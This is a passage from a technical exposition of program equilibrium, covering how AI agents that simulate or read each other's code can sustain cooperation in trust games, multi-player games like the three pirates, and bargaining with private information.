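| **Player 1 walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays without simulating** | 0, 0 | −150, 150 | 100, 100 |
| **Player 1 simulates** | −c, 0 | 150 − c, −150 | 200 − c, −10 |

If simulation is free, player 1 always simulates, so player 2 would lose in both games and walks out. If simulation is too expensive to use, player 2 prefers the guessing game, so player 1 walks out. Either way, both players get 0.

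At a cost of 101, it is worth simulating to avoid being cheated in the guessing game, which makes a difference of 300, but not to steal from the joint project, which gains only 100. In equilibrium, player 2 offers the guessing game once in 200 times, and player 1 simulates about 26% of the time. Player 1 averages 98.75 and player 2 about 71. (Kovařík and colleagues give player 2 a payoff of 75, because their calculation counts the theft as 0 instead of −10.)

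Player 2 would do even better if the penalty for losing the guessing game were larger. If the penalty were 1,000, player 1 could deter player 2 from stealing by simulating only 5% of the time. There would be fewer thefts, and player 2's average payoff would rise to about 95.

### When the simulated player can randomise unpredictably

So far, a simulation has revealed the exact action the other player will take. But if an AI bases its choice on random numbers that nobody can reproduce, Alice learns only how likely it is to cooperate. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) show in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* that simulation then no longer helps in the simple trust game.

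Suppose Bobble plans to submit an AI that always cooperates. Once Alice has simulated an AI, she has already spent the fee, so she will trust any AI that cooperates at least 80% of the time (assuming she trusts it when indifferent). Bobble therefore does better with an AI that cooperates exactly 80% of the time. When Alice trusts this AI, Bobble averages 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 150 = 50 instead of 25.

Alice averages 0 against this AI before paying the fee. Simulating would only lose her 7, so she never does it, and without simulation she walks out as before. Kovařík and colleagues extend this negative result to games in which player 2 sees player 1's action before choosing its own, provided player 2 never picks a response when another would be better for both. The trust game is one of these games because the AI's choice matters only after Alice has trusted it.

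Simulation can help again if Alice has a safer way to cooperate. For instance, she might register her business where taxes are higher but banks are more secure, without the AI knowing. The 2024 paper uses slightly different payoffs for this example:

| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts fully** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Alice trusts partially** | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

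If the AI cooperates with probability p, full trust earns Alice 120p − 100 and partial trust earns her 35p − 25. Full trust earns more when p is above 15/17, or about 88%. If the AI cooperates less often than this, Alice switches to partial trust, and the AI's owner loses more than it gains from the extra defection. At 15/17, Alice still averages about 5.9, so she has something to gain by checking.

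If simulating reduces Alice's payoff by 2, the owner submits the 88% cooperator 92% of the time and, the other 8% of the time, an AI that always defects. Alice simulates with probability 9/29 and otherwise trusts partially without simulating. She averages about 3.4 and the owner about 17.2, while both would get 0 if simulation were unavailable. The general theorem requires player 2's payoff from cooperating under full trust to be high enough compared with the other payoffs.

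Simulation can also help when the players need both trust and coordination. Here, each player chooses project A, project B or neither.

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B | Player 2 opts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses A** | Trust game A | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Player 1 chooses B** | 0, 0 | Trust game B | 0, 1 |
| **Player 1 opts out** | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the players choose the same project, they play a trust game. The two trust games differ only in what player 1 gets for walking out.

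| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 trusts, in A or B** | 20, 20 | −99, 40 |
| **Player 1 walks out of A** | 9, −99 | 9, −99 |
| **Player 1 walks out of B** | 10, −99 | 10, −99 |

Without simulation, player 2 would defect in either project, player 1 would walk out, and player 2 would get −99. Player 2 therefore opts out, so player 1 does too, and both get 1.

When player 1 can simulate player 2's program, player 2 can submit one that cooperates just often enough for player 1 to trust it, which is about 91% of the time in A and 92% in B. Player 2 then averages 21.85 in A and 21.68 in B, while player 1 gets 9 in A and 10 in B, so player 2 prefers A and player 1 prefers B. If simulation costs 0.9, there is an equilibrium in which player 2 chooses A 10% of the time and B otherwise. Player 1 simulates more than 99% of the time, and otherwise chooses B and trusts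 player 2 without simulating. Player 1 averages 9 and player 2 averages 21.68.

In the simple trust game, Bobble could take away everything Alice gained by checking. Player 2 can't do that in this game, because player 1 also learns from the simulation which project to choose.

Unpredictable randomness also protects secrets. A simulation can't reveal a randomly generated password before player 2 has drawn it, so both founders can safely cooperate. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in some games simulation helps both players only if it cannot predict the simulated player's random choices. They also show that deciding whether this kind of simulation helps is NP-hard, so there is probably no quick test that works for every game.

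### When both programs can read each other

In a program game, both players can read each other's code for free. Cooper and colleagues examine two trust games of this kind. In both, a sender can keep $3 or send it to a receiver, in which case it doubles to $6. In the first game, the receiver can be charitable and return $4, or be greedy and return $2.

| | Receiver is greedy | Receiver is charitable |
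|---|---|---|
| **Sender keeps** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **Sender sends** | 2, 4 | 4, 2 |

In the second game, a greedy receiver returns nothing.

| | Receiver is greedy | Receiver is fair |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender keeps** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **Sender sends** | 0, 6 | 4, 2 |

With shared randomness, ε-grounded programs can support the payoffs (4, 2) in both games. Without it, they can't do so in the second game. Suppose the sender's program simulates the receiver's program once and sends the money only if it sees a fair return. The receiver can then submit a program that is greedy with probability q. The simulation and the real run use different random numbers, so the sender keeps the money with probability q, regardless of what the receiver actually does. The receiver averages

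(1 − q)[2(1 − q) + 6q] = 2 + 2q − 4q².

This is more than 2 for any q between 0 and ½, and it peaks at 2.25 when q is ¼. Cooper and colleagues' programs simulate many imaginary earlier rounds, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the receiver's program can use the same random number to decide what to do in every round. Either all the simulations then show greed or none do.

The solution is to give the players different kinds of program. The receiver submits a constant program that is always fair. The sender's program runs the receiver's program twice, with independent random numbers, and sends the money only if both runs are fair. If the receiver switches to being greedy with probability q, it averages

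(1 − q)²(2 + 4q) = 2 − 6q² + 4q³,

which is never more than 2. The sender gets 4, the highest payoff it can get in the game, so neither player gains by switching.

The sender needs more simulations when the receiver gains more from greed. If greed gives the receiver at most n + 1 times as much as fairness, n independent simulations are enough. Greed gives twice as much in the first game, so one simulation is enough, and three times as much in the second, so two are enough. Bobble gets six times as much from defecting, so Alice's program would need five.

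In the first game, suppose the players plan for the sender to send the money and the receiver to be greedy about half the time, which gives each player about 3. Cooper and colleagues' programs can distinguish this planned greed from extra greed because they take the simulated round's number into account, whereas a program that looks only at the receiver's last action cannot. The receiver's program is charitable in odd rounds and greedy in even ones, and the sender's program keeps the money if the latest simulated round was an odd one in which the receiver was greedy. For small enough ε, this is an equilibrium even without shared randomness.

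### A sender that looks for a proof

A proof-based sender also works in the second game. Like FairBot, it sends the money exactly when it can prove that the receiver's program will be fair towards it. If the receiver's program is always fair, the proof is short, because the sender only has to read the program's text. The players then get 4 and 2. If the program is greedy even 1% of the time, the sender can't prove that it will be fair and keeps the money, so the receiver gets 0. The receiver therefore can't gain by switching, and the programs need neither shared randomness nor repeated simulations.

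This sender also works with receivers that check it in return. If the receiver submits its own FairBot, whether proof-based or ε-grounded, the players get 4 and 2 for the same reasons as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The sender that simulates the receiver twice does badly against a receiver that simulates it back. Each simulation of the receiver may start a simulation of the sender, which starts two more of the receiver, and so on. If ε is 0.1, a run of the receiver's program has a 1 in 9 chance of finishing. This sender therefore relies on the receiver's program being simple.

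The receiver has little reason to use a more complicated program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who always cooperates loses 1 against a defector. In the trust game, a receiver that is always fair loses nothing if the sender keeps the money, since it would get 0 whatever it did. It could earn more by being unfair only against a sender that trusts everyone. Since only the sender needs protection, only the sender's program needs to check the other player's code. The receiver helps most by submitting a program that is easy to read.

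The players can still disagree about how to divide the gain. If the sender always sends and the receiver is greedy with probability g, the sender gets 4 − 4g and the receiver gets 2 + 4g, for a total of 6. The sender does at least as well as by keeping the money if g is at most ¼. If the sender's program sends whenever sending is no worse than keeping, the receiver has a reason to choose g = ¼, which leaves the sender with 3, no more than it started with. Bobble's 80% cooperator exploits Alice in the same way. The sender can get 4 instead by requiring proof that the receiver will always be fair.

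The sender also loses much less by insisting than a player in Chicken, who loses 10 by refusing to give way to DareBot. If the receiver has already committed to being greedy a quarter of the time, the sender loses nothing by keeping the money, while the receiver gets 0 instead of 3. If the receiver is greedy only 10% of the time, the sender loses 0.6 by keeping the money and the receiver loses 2.4. The receiver therefore has little to gain from committing to greed unless it expects the sender to give in.

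## Games with three or more players

With three or more players, programs that simulate each other may never finish, and when someone defects, the others may be unable to tell who defected first. Text-matching programs avoid both problems because they don't run each other, and if one program's text differs from the rest, they punish the player who submitted it. Tennenholtz's folk theorem therefore holds for any number of players, but its equilibria are as fragile as with two players. More robust designs are harder to extend to more players, and even the recent framework of Duclaux and colleagues covers only two.

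### Why simulations multiply

In a two-player game, an ε-grounded program starts at most one simulation, so the simulations form a single chain that soon ends. With three players, the obvious extension is to act immediately with probability ε and otherwise simulate both opponents. If ε is 0.1, each program starts 1.8 simulations on average. Those start 3.24 more, which start 5.83 more, and so on.

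Cooper and colleagues calculate how likely such a program is to finish. Let hₜ be the probability that a run finishes with simulations nested at most t deep. A run without any simulations has probability ε, so h₀ = ε. To finish within t levels, the program must either act immediately or start two simulations that each finish within t − 1 levels:

hₜ = ε + (1 − ε)(hₜ₋₁)².

If hₜ₋₁ is at most ε/(1 − ε), then

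hₜ ≤ ε + ε²/(1 − ε) = ε/(1 − ε).

Since h₀ is below this bound, hₜ is below it for every t. When ε is less than ½, the bound is less than 1, so the program may run forever. With ε = 0.1, a run has at most a 1 in 9 chance of finishing, and the chance that all three players' programs finish is at most 1 in 729.

Programs with ε above ½ do finish, but they act without looking most of the time, so their threats are weak. Take a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperator adds 1 to every player's payoff, including its own, and each defector adds 2 to its own payoff only. A player gains 1 by defecting and loses 1 for each other player who defects in return. If both opponents defect whenever they see a defection, a player who always defects loses 2(1 − ε) on average. When ε is above ½, this loss is smaller than the gain of 1.

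In this game, one simulation is enough. Suppose each program acts immediately with probability ε, and otherwise simulates one randomly chosen opponent and copies its action. If player 1 defects with probability q, each of the others defects with some probability p. Half of their simulations are of player 1 and half are of each other, so

p = (1 − ε)(q + p)/2, which gives p = q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε).

Player 1 gains q and loses 2p by defecting, so it has no incentive to defect if ε is at most 1/3. The programs could also simulate each other in a circle, with player 1 simulating player 2, player 2 simulating player 3, and player 3 simulating player 1.

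### Whom to punish

Copying a random opponent works because defecting hurts everyone at once, so nobody needs to know who defected first. Cooper and colleagues construct a game in which players do need to know this. Players 2 and 3 each cooperate or defect, while Player 1 can only move payoff from one of them to the other. Each player's total payoff is the sum of what the three choices give them.

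| Choice | Referee | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 2 cooperates** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Player 2 defects** | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| **Player 3 cooperates** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Player 3 defects** | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| **Referee does nothing** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Referee punishes player 2** | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| **Referee punishes player 3** | 0 | 3 | −3 |

If players 2 and 3 cooperate and the referee does nothing, everyone gets 6. Player 2 gains 5 by defecting. If player 3 defects in return, player 2 loses only 3, so the referee must also take 3 from player 2 to make defecting unprofitable.

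A referee that simulates one player at random can't reliably punish the right one. Suppose player 2 always defects, and player 3's program sees this in a simulation and defects in return. The referee then sees a defection whichever player it simulates. Half the time it simulates player 2 and punishes the right player. The other half it simulates player 3, who is only retaliating, and adds 3 to player 2's payoff. On average the punishment and the added payoff cancel out, so player 2 still gains 2 by defecting.

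The referee can't deter both players by simulating one more often than the other. To deter player 2, the probability of simulating player 2 would have to exceed that of simulating player 3 by at least 2/3, and deterring player 3 would require the reverse.

### Programs that choose a round

The programs from the Chicken section, which share a stream of random numbers and act as if they were in a repeated game, avoid both problems. Cooper and colleagues designed them for any number of players. Each program uses the stream to work out which round it is in, simulates every player's program, including its own, in all the earlier rounds, and chooses an action based on that history.

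For example, let ε be 0.1 and let the stream begin 0.42, 0.87, 0.31, 0.05. The fourth number is the first below ε, so the program is in round 4. It places other programs in earlier rounds by removing numbers from the front of the stream. A program that receives the stream from 0.87 onwards is in round 3, and one that receives it from 0.31 onwards is in round 2. A program that receives it from 0.05 onwards is in round 1 and acts immediately.

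A program simulates only earlier rounds, so the nested simulations must end. This remains true if the players choose different values of ε, or if one of them submits a different kind of program, such as one that runs the other two on the stream it was given. A simulated program has no information about how many rounds come after its own, so its action can't depend on whether that action is the real one.

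The referee can also see from the history who defected first. Suppose the referee punishes the first defector, and players 2 and 3 cooperate until someone defects and then defect themselves. If player 2 starts defecting in some round, that round is the real one with probability ε, and player 2 gains 5. Otherwise the others have seen the defection by the time the real round comes, and player 2 gets at most 8 − 3 = 5 instead of 6. Player 2 doesn't benefit from defecting if 5ε ≤ 1 − ε, so ε can be at most 1/6.

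These programs always finish, but they can take a very long time. When ε is 0.1, a program has nine earlier rounds on average. In a three-player game, a program with nine earlier rounds sets off 4⁹ = 262,144 runs, including its own. The average running time is infinite if ε is below ½, because the number of runs grows faster with each extra round than the probability of that round shrinks. Nearly all the runs are repeats. There are only three programs to simulate in each of the nine rounds, so 27 simulations would be enough. If the programs store and reuse each result, the average running time is finite and grows only as a power of 1/ε.

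### The folk theorem with shared randomness

In a repeated game that ends after each round with probability ε, players add up their payoffs from all the rounds. In the program game, only the real round counts, but a program doesn't know which round that is. Each round therefore matters in proportion to its chance of being real, and that chance falls at the same rate as the chance that the repeated game lasts that long. Cooper and colleagues prove that a player's average payoff in the program game is ε times the average total in the repeated game. This holds even if one player submits a different program, as long as all the programs halt.

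Results about repeated games therefore carry over. For any number of players, if payoffs are feasible with shared randomness and give each player strictly more than their minimax payoff, some equilibrium of these programs produces them when ε is small enough.

### Three pirates

Cooper and colleagues use another game to show how much depends on the shared stream. Three pirates have stolen 30 gold pieces. Each can cooperate, defect by trying to take too much, or hire a lawyer to enforce a fair split. It takes two lawyers to stop a defector.

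| What the pirates do | Gold pieces |
|---|---|
| **All cooperate** | 10 each |
| **One hires a lawyer, the others cooperate** | 9 for the one who hires, 10 for each of the others |
| **Two or three hire lawyers** | 9 each, whatever the third pirate does |
| **One or two defect, at most one hires a lawyer** | 14 for each defector, 0 for the rest |
| **All defect** | 14 each for pirates 1 and 2, 0 for pirate 3 |

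Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the base game, since any pirate could defect and get 14. With shared randomness, each pirate can submit a program that cooperates if everyone cooperated in every earlier round, and otherwise hires a lawyer. A pirate who starts defecting gains 4 if that round is the real one. If not, the other two hire lawyers in the real round, and the defector gets 9 instead of 10. Defecting brings no expected gain if 4ε ≤ 1 − ε, so all three can get 10 if ε is at most 1/5.

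Suppose each program has its own private stream of random numbers and passes shortened versions of it to the programs it simulates. Pirate 1 can then use the receiver's trick from the second trust game and let the same random number decide its action in every round. Its program finds the first number below ε and defects if the next number is below ¾. Each of the other two pirates sees a defection with probability ¾, independently of what the other sees and of what pirate 1 really does.

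If they respond to a defection by hiring lawyers, both do so only 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 then gets 9. The rest of the time, pirate 1 gets 14 with probability ¾ and 10 otherwise, or 13 on average. Pirate 1's overall average is

9 × 9/16 + 13 × 7/16 = 10.75.

If they respond by defecting, pirate 1 still gets 14 whenever it defects and averages about 10.66. Mixing the two responses doesn't help them. Pirate 1 therefore does better than 10, so mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium.

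### What simulation can't do

In the trust game, the sender could defeat this trick by simulating the receiver twice, because the receiver's program was constant. But all three pirates are tempted to defect, so they have to simulate one another to check for defection.

Cooper and colleagues prove that no design based only on simulation can get all three pirates to cooperate without shared randomness. Their theorem covers programs that learn about the other players' programs only by running them, either against each other or against programs that also only simulate. It does not cover programs that punish a defector by refusing to halt.

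A program's level is the depth of the simulations it starts. The level is 0 if the program acts immediately, 1 if it runs only programs that act immediately, and so on. The level varies with the program's random numbers. A program at level 5 can simulate only runs at levels 0 to 4. So if pirate 1 defects only at level 5 or above, the others can detect this only when they are at level 6 or above.

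Let t be the highest level that pirate 1's program reaches or exceeds with probability at least ¾, and let pirate 1 defect at level t or above. The others can't deter this by defecting, because even if they always defected, pirate 1 would average at least 14 × ¾ = 10.5. They have to hire lawyers. Suppose pirate 3 always does, and pirate 2 does so with probability s. If pirate 1 defects with probability p, its gain is

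4p(1 − s) − s.

This is zero or less only if s is at least 4p/(4p + 1), which is at least ¾ when p is at least ¾. Pirate 2 must therefore reach level t + 1 or above with probability at least ¾.

But pirate 2 could also defect at those levels, so by the same argument pirate 1 must reach level t + 2 or above with probability at least ¾. This is impossible, because t was the highest level that pirate 1 reaches that often. At least one of the two therefore has a profitable way to defect.

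Programs that look for proofs can escape this problem. Suppose each pirate's program cooperates if it can prove that both others will cooperate, and otherwise hires a lawyer. Let P, Q and R be the statements that pirates 1, 2 and 3 cooperate. A proof of all three would make all three programs cooperate, so

□(P ∧ Q ∧ R) → (P ∧ Q ∧ R),

and by Löb's theorem they do cooperate. If pirate 1 switches to a program that defects ¾ of the time, neither of the others can prove that it will cooperate. Both hire lawyers, and pirate 1 gets 9. As with FairBot, this works only if the programs' code is simple enough to prove things about.

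The players can also try to create shared randomness themselves. Cooper and colleagues suggest that each player include a random string of bits, called a seed, in the program they submit. The programs then combine all the seeds into one and use it to generate a common stream. As with the two firms' sealed numbers, no player can bias the result if another player chose at random. This requires more than simulation because the programs have to read each other's seeds. A finite seed allows only finitely many streams, so there is a last possible round, and a program that could detect that round could safely defect in it. Cooper and colleagues hope that long seeds would make this impractical to exploit, but leave the details to later work.

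### Games whose payoffs add up

The referee game doesn't need shared randomness, because each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one from each player's action. Player 2 loses 3 if the referee punishes player 2 and another 3 if player 3 defects, whether or not these happen in the same game, so only the probability of each action matters. Cooper and colleagues prove that in games of this kind, which include the three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, programs with private streams can reach all feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than their minimax payoff.

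The pirates' payoffs don't add up in this way, because one pirate's lawyer is useless against a defector unless another pirate also hires a lawyer. Many real arrangements have such thresholds, such as a strike that succeeds only if enough workers join.

Researchers don't know exactly which outcomes simulation can support in games with thresholds, partly because different players may need to simulate to different depths. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, 99 citizens pay or evade taxes under a government that can remain liberal or become a dictatorship. Dictatorship slightly benefits the government unless all 99 citizens respond by evading, which ruins it. The citizens act independently, so each must be very likely to notice a dictatorship for the threat to deter the government. A citizen who rarely evades will usually be paying when the government responds with dictatorship, and then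 loses only 0.1. To deter such evasion, the government must be about ten times as likely to notice it as the citizen is to evade.

If every program stops with a fixed probability at each level, these requirements conflict, because the citizens would have to reach low levels more often than the government and high levels less often. The theorem doesn't rule out a solution in which the government usually acts without simulating but occasionally simulates about 100 levels deep, while the citizens almost always simulate exactly one level. Nobody has yet shown that programs can implement this solution.

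### A shared simulator

The players could all watch the same simulation instead of simulating each other separately. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, study a device that runs all the players' agents together and shows them the result before they act. The simulated agents have the same device, so they first watch a simulation of their own. Each time, there is a small probability, such as 1%, that the device runs no simulation and the agents must act without one.

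The simulations must be nested, because if the device ran only one, agents that had seen it would know they were real and would defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With nested simulations, an agent that has watched seven rounds may be real or part of an eighth round that others are watching. Kovarik and colleagues prove that this setup is equivalent to a repeated game, which again gives a folk theorem for any number of players. The pirates can all get 10 because they all see the same history and therefore hire their lawyers at the same time.

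Cooper and colleagues describe their programs as roughly a version of this device without a central operator. The device handles halting and coordinates randomness, and the agents don't have to read any code. But the players need either an operator they trust or cryptography that lets them run the simulation together.

For example, Alice and Bob would each give a large sum to a charity if the other did too. They authorise Cecile to donate up to $100,000 on behalf of each. Each gives her a program that reads the amounts from the nested simulations and outputs an amount to donate. She runs the programs and donates the final amounts. The programs receive only lists of numbers, so they can't tell a simulation from the real decision. If the programs had to make the payments through their owners' online bank accounts, Cecile would need to build convincing copies of the banks' systems for the simulations.

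The device must also have no known limit on the number of nested simulations it runs. If it runs at most three, agents that have seen all three know they are real, so they defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents that have seen two then know that cooperating won't influence anyone, so they defect as well, and the same reasoning leads agents at every earlier level to defect.

Like other folk theorems, this one allows unfair equilibria. One agent could demand that the other accept being exploited whenever the number of simulations is divisible by 10, and threaten to defect forever if it refuses. Kovarik and colleagues expect the device to help in practice, because everyone has to agree to use it and nobody would agree unless they expected to gain.

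### When groups deviate together

A program equilibrium only guarantees that no player gains by switching alone. If pirates 1 and 2 both defect, they get 14 each whatever program pirate 3 submits, with or without shared randomness. They don't need to make a pact to do this. If pirate 1 openly submits a program that always defects, pirate 2 does best to defect too, since defecting earns 14 and hiring a lawyer earns at most 9. The fair split therefore also fails the test of commitment incentives.

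A strong equilibrium is one in which no group of players can change their actions so that every member of the group gains. *Stability Scores* (2011) also defines a version that considers only groups up to a given size. In the pirates' game, the fair split is not a strong equilibrium, but the outcome in which two pirates rob pirate 3 is, because both defectors already get the highest possible payoff.

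In other games, cooperation can withstand players deviating together. In the three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, everyone gets 3 if all cooperate. Suppose each player's program defects unless both others cooperate. If two players deviate together, the third defects, and the two get at most 4 in total, compared with 6 before. All three can't gain together either, because full cooperation already gives the highest total. In the referee game, players 2 and 3 would each get 8 instead of 6 by defecting together, but the referee can deter this by punishing one of them, who then gets only 5.

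Strong equilibria are rare in ordinary games. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied whether they would be more common with a mediator, a trusted party that plays on behalf of anyone who asks. Everyone knows in advance how the mediator will play, and no one has to use it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it could cooperate for both players if both join and defect for a player who joins alone. This resembles text-matching, where players submit an agreed text instead of joining a mediator.

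According to *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Monderer and Tennenholtz showed that in symmetric games, where all players have the same position, a mediator can always make the outcome with the highest total payoff stable against deviations by a single player. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) reports that they also proved that several classes of mediators guarantee strong equilibria. In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz consider mediators that differ in how much they know, and find a natural class that can make fair and efficient outcomes stable against deviations by groups. A program that reads the other players' code is in a similar position to a well-informed mediator. But neither can protect pirate 3, since pirates 1 and 2 can refuse to take part and defect.

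The fair split also fails a weaker requirement than strong equilibrium. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* describes this requirement, under which a group's deviation counts only if the result is itself a Nash equilibrium, which rules out pacts that a member could gain by breaking. The pact between pirates 1 and 2 still counts, because neither could gain by breaking it.

Checking for group deviations also becomes harder as the number of players grows. Three players can form 7 groups, counting single players, while 20 players can form more than a million.

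## Bargaining with private information

So far, the players have known how much each outcome is worth to everyone, but in real bargaining they often don't. A buyer doesn't know how little the seller would accept, and a country may not know how strong its rival's army is. Game theorists call a player's private information about its own situation its "type".

Reading a player's code does not necessarily reveal the player's type. A car buyer could submit the program "offer half of what the car is worth to me" and keep the value in a separate file, so that the seller's program can read the rule but not the value. If the buyer writes the value into the program, or chooses a different program for each value, the code reveals it.

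### Why players hide what they know

Suppose a seller values a used car at $0 or $80, and a buyer values it at $20 or $100. All four combinations are equally likely, and each side knows only its own value. They should trade unless the seller's value is $80 and the buyer's is $20. Trade gains $100, $20 and $20 in the other three cases, so the average gain over all four is $35.

The buyer and seller might agree to report their figures and set the price halfway between them. An honest buyer with a value of $100 then pays $50 if the seller's cost is $0 and $90 if it is $80, for an average gain of $30. If this buyer claims a value of $20 instead, only the $0 seller will trade, but the price falls to $10, so the buyer gains $90 half the time, or $45 on average. The $0 seller has the same reason to claim a cost of $80, and if both lie, they never trade.

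Changing the price rule doesn't help. A $20 buyer must at least break even on average, or they wouldn't take part. A $100 buyer who poses as a $20 buyer gets the car in the same half of the cases for the same payments, but values it $80 more, so gains at least $40 on average. An honest $100 buyer must therefore get at least $40, and by the same reasoning so must an honest $0 seller. Each of these types occurs half the time, so the two sides together need at least $40 on average, but trade produces only $35.

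Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a general version in 1983. If the two values are independent and come from overlapping ranges, no voluntary bargaining procedure can, without an outside subsidy, ensure that every worthwhile trade happens.

War raises a similar problem. Fighting destroys lives and wealth, so two countries would both do better to divide the disputed territory according to their chances of winning. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon gave two reasons why rational countries might still fight. The countries may be unable to bind themselves to a settlement, and they have an incentive to misrepresent their strength. A weak country would get more territory if its rival believed it was strong, so the rival has reason to doubt any claim of strength, even a true one.

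### A war that inspectors can't prevent

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries that dispute a territory worth 1. Country 1 offers country 2 a share, and country 2 accepts or goes to war. The paper describes the game in symbols, but as a numerical example, suppose country 2 wins a war with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 1 thinks country 2 is strong with probability ¼.

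A strong country 2 expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from war, so it rejects anything less. A weak one accepts 0.2. If country 1 offers 0.6, it avoids war and keeps 0.4. If it offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when country 2 is weak and gets 0.2 from war when country 2 is strong, for an average of 0.65. It therefore offers 0.2, and the countries fight whenever country 2 is strong. Country 1 makes the same offer as long as it thinks country 2 is strong with probability below 2/3.

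Inspectors could prevent the war if they learned only country 2's strength. A strong country 2 would lose nothing by admitting them, because country 1 would then offer 0.6, so country 1 could conclude that country 2 was weak if it refused inspection. Economists call this process unravelling.

But in the example, inspectors also discover a weak point, which is in one of two places. Suppose that if country 1 attacks the right place, it gains 0.05 and country 2 loses 0.2, while if it attacks the wrong place, it loses 0.1. Country 1 wouldn't attack on a guess, but it would after an inspection. A strong country 2 would then end up with 0.4 instead of the 0.6 it expects from war, so it keeps the inspectors out.

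### Conditional disclosure

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, country 2 discloses its type only if country 1 has committed not to exploit the information.

1. Chance determines the players' types, and each player learns only its own.
2. The players simultaneously submit commitment devices, which work like programs.
3. Each device reads the others and decides, separately for each other player, whether to disclose its owner's type. It can stay silent but can't present a false type.
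4. All the devices see the same random number.
5. Each device chooses an action based on the other devices, the random number and the types disclosed to it.

"I disclose if you disclose and play your part" sounds circular, because each side seems to wait for the other. The simplest devices avoid this by comparing texts, like CliqueBot:

> Disclose my type to every player who has submitted this same device. If everyone has, play my part of the agreed plan. Otherwise, help punish whoever has not.

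Each player submits the same program whatever its type, so reading the program doesn't reveal the type. A player who submits a different program doesn't learn the others' types, but the others still disclose their types to each other and can use them to coordinate the punishment.

In the war example, the plan could have country 1 offer a share equal to country 2's chance of winning and leave the weak point alone. A strong country 2 then gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, and country 1 gets 0.3 instead of 0.2. But when country 2 is weak, country 1 gets 0.7 instead of 0.8, which lowers its average from 0.65 to 0.6. Country 1 therefore agrees only if country 2 threatens to fight otherwise, which would leave country 1 with 0.5. If the plan instead gives a weak country 2 only 0.2, country 1 averages 0.675, and neither country does worse than before.

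### The folk theorem

According to DiGiovanni and Clifton's folk theorem, players can reach a set of payoffs in equilibrium exactly when two conditions hold. First, some plan produces those payoffs, and this plan may depend on everyone's types and on shared randomness. Second, for each player, the others have a punishment under which no type of that player would expect more than the plan gives it.

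The punishment in (b) can depend on the punishers' own types but not on the type of the player they punish, who may have disclosed nothing. The punished player must choose a response without knowing the punishers' types.

If the game without devices has an equilibrium, some efficient plan meets both conditions, because the plan can improve on that equilibrium for every combination of types. The same holds with full information.

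The car buyer and seller can therefore make every worthwhile trade. Their devices disclose both figures and split the difference, and don't trade with anyone who submits a different device. A buyer who values the car at $100 gains $30 on average. Lying would earn that buyer $45, but the buyer can't present a false value, and staying silent earns nothing. Each side averages $17.50, so together they get the full $35.

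The countries still have to choose the same plan. When country 2 is strong, both prefer any share between 0.6 and 0.8 to war, so they can miscoordinate just as they can with full information.

### What earlier commitments could achieve

Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, studied conditional commitments without verifiable disclosure. Her players can reach exactly the payoffs that meet conditions like (a) and (b) and are also incentive compatible, meaning that no type would gain by pretending to be another. This extra condition rules out both solutions above, because a $100 buyer would claim to be a $20 buyer and a weak country would claim to be strong.

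In *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2012), players write contracts that depend on the code numbers of each other's contracts. A player can submit a different contract for each type, so the contracts can reveal types, but a player who deviates then learns them too. Peters and Szentes's 2009 draft shows the harm this does in a game where player 1 has one of two equally likely types and player 2 has no private information.

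| | Type 1, player 2 goes left | Type 1, player 2 goes right | Type 2, player 2 goes left | Type 2, player 2 goes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 goes up** | 3, 3 | −1, 4 | 2, −1 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 goes down** | 0, 4 | 2, −1 | −1, 4 | 3, 3 |

Both players would like to get 3 each by playing up and left when player 1 is type 1, and down and right when player 1 is type 2. Player 2 can match its choice to the type only if player 1's contract reveals it. But player 2 could instead submit a contract that leaves its own choice open, and decide after reading the type. Suppose player 1 is type 1 and punishes this by going up with probability π. Player 2 gets 4 − π by going left and 5π − 1 by going right. The better of these is lowest at π = 5/6, where player 2 gets 19/6, or about 3.17. This is still more than 3, so player 2 gains by deviating.

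If player 1 can hide its type from a deviator, it can play down when it is type 1 and up when it is type 2. If player 2 deviates, it then gets 4 or −1 with equal probability whichever move it makes, an average of 1.5, so it prefers to keep to the plan. The table compares the results of the three approaches in the examples.

| | Every worthwhile car trade | Peace, with 0.7 for a strong country 2 and 0.2 for a weak one | 3 each in the game above |
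|---|---|---|---|
| **Forges** | No | No | Yes |
| **Peters and Szentes** | No | No | No |
| **DiGiovanni and Clifton** | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Peters and Szentes's contracts do as well as a mediator if types are independent and each player's payoffs depend only on its own type, because a deviator then gains nothing by learning the others' types. The car sale meets both conditions, but even a mediator has to give the buyer and seller a reason to be honest, so some worthwhile trades still fail.

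### Disclosure by simulation

Devices that compare program texts are as fragile as CliqueBot. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore adapt the ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates immediately with a small probability. With private information, a program can't always cooperate immediately, because its part of the plan may depend on types it hasn't learned yet.

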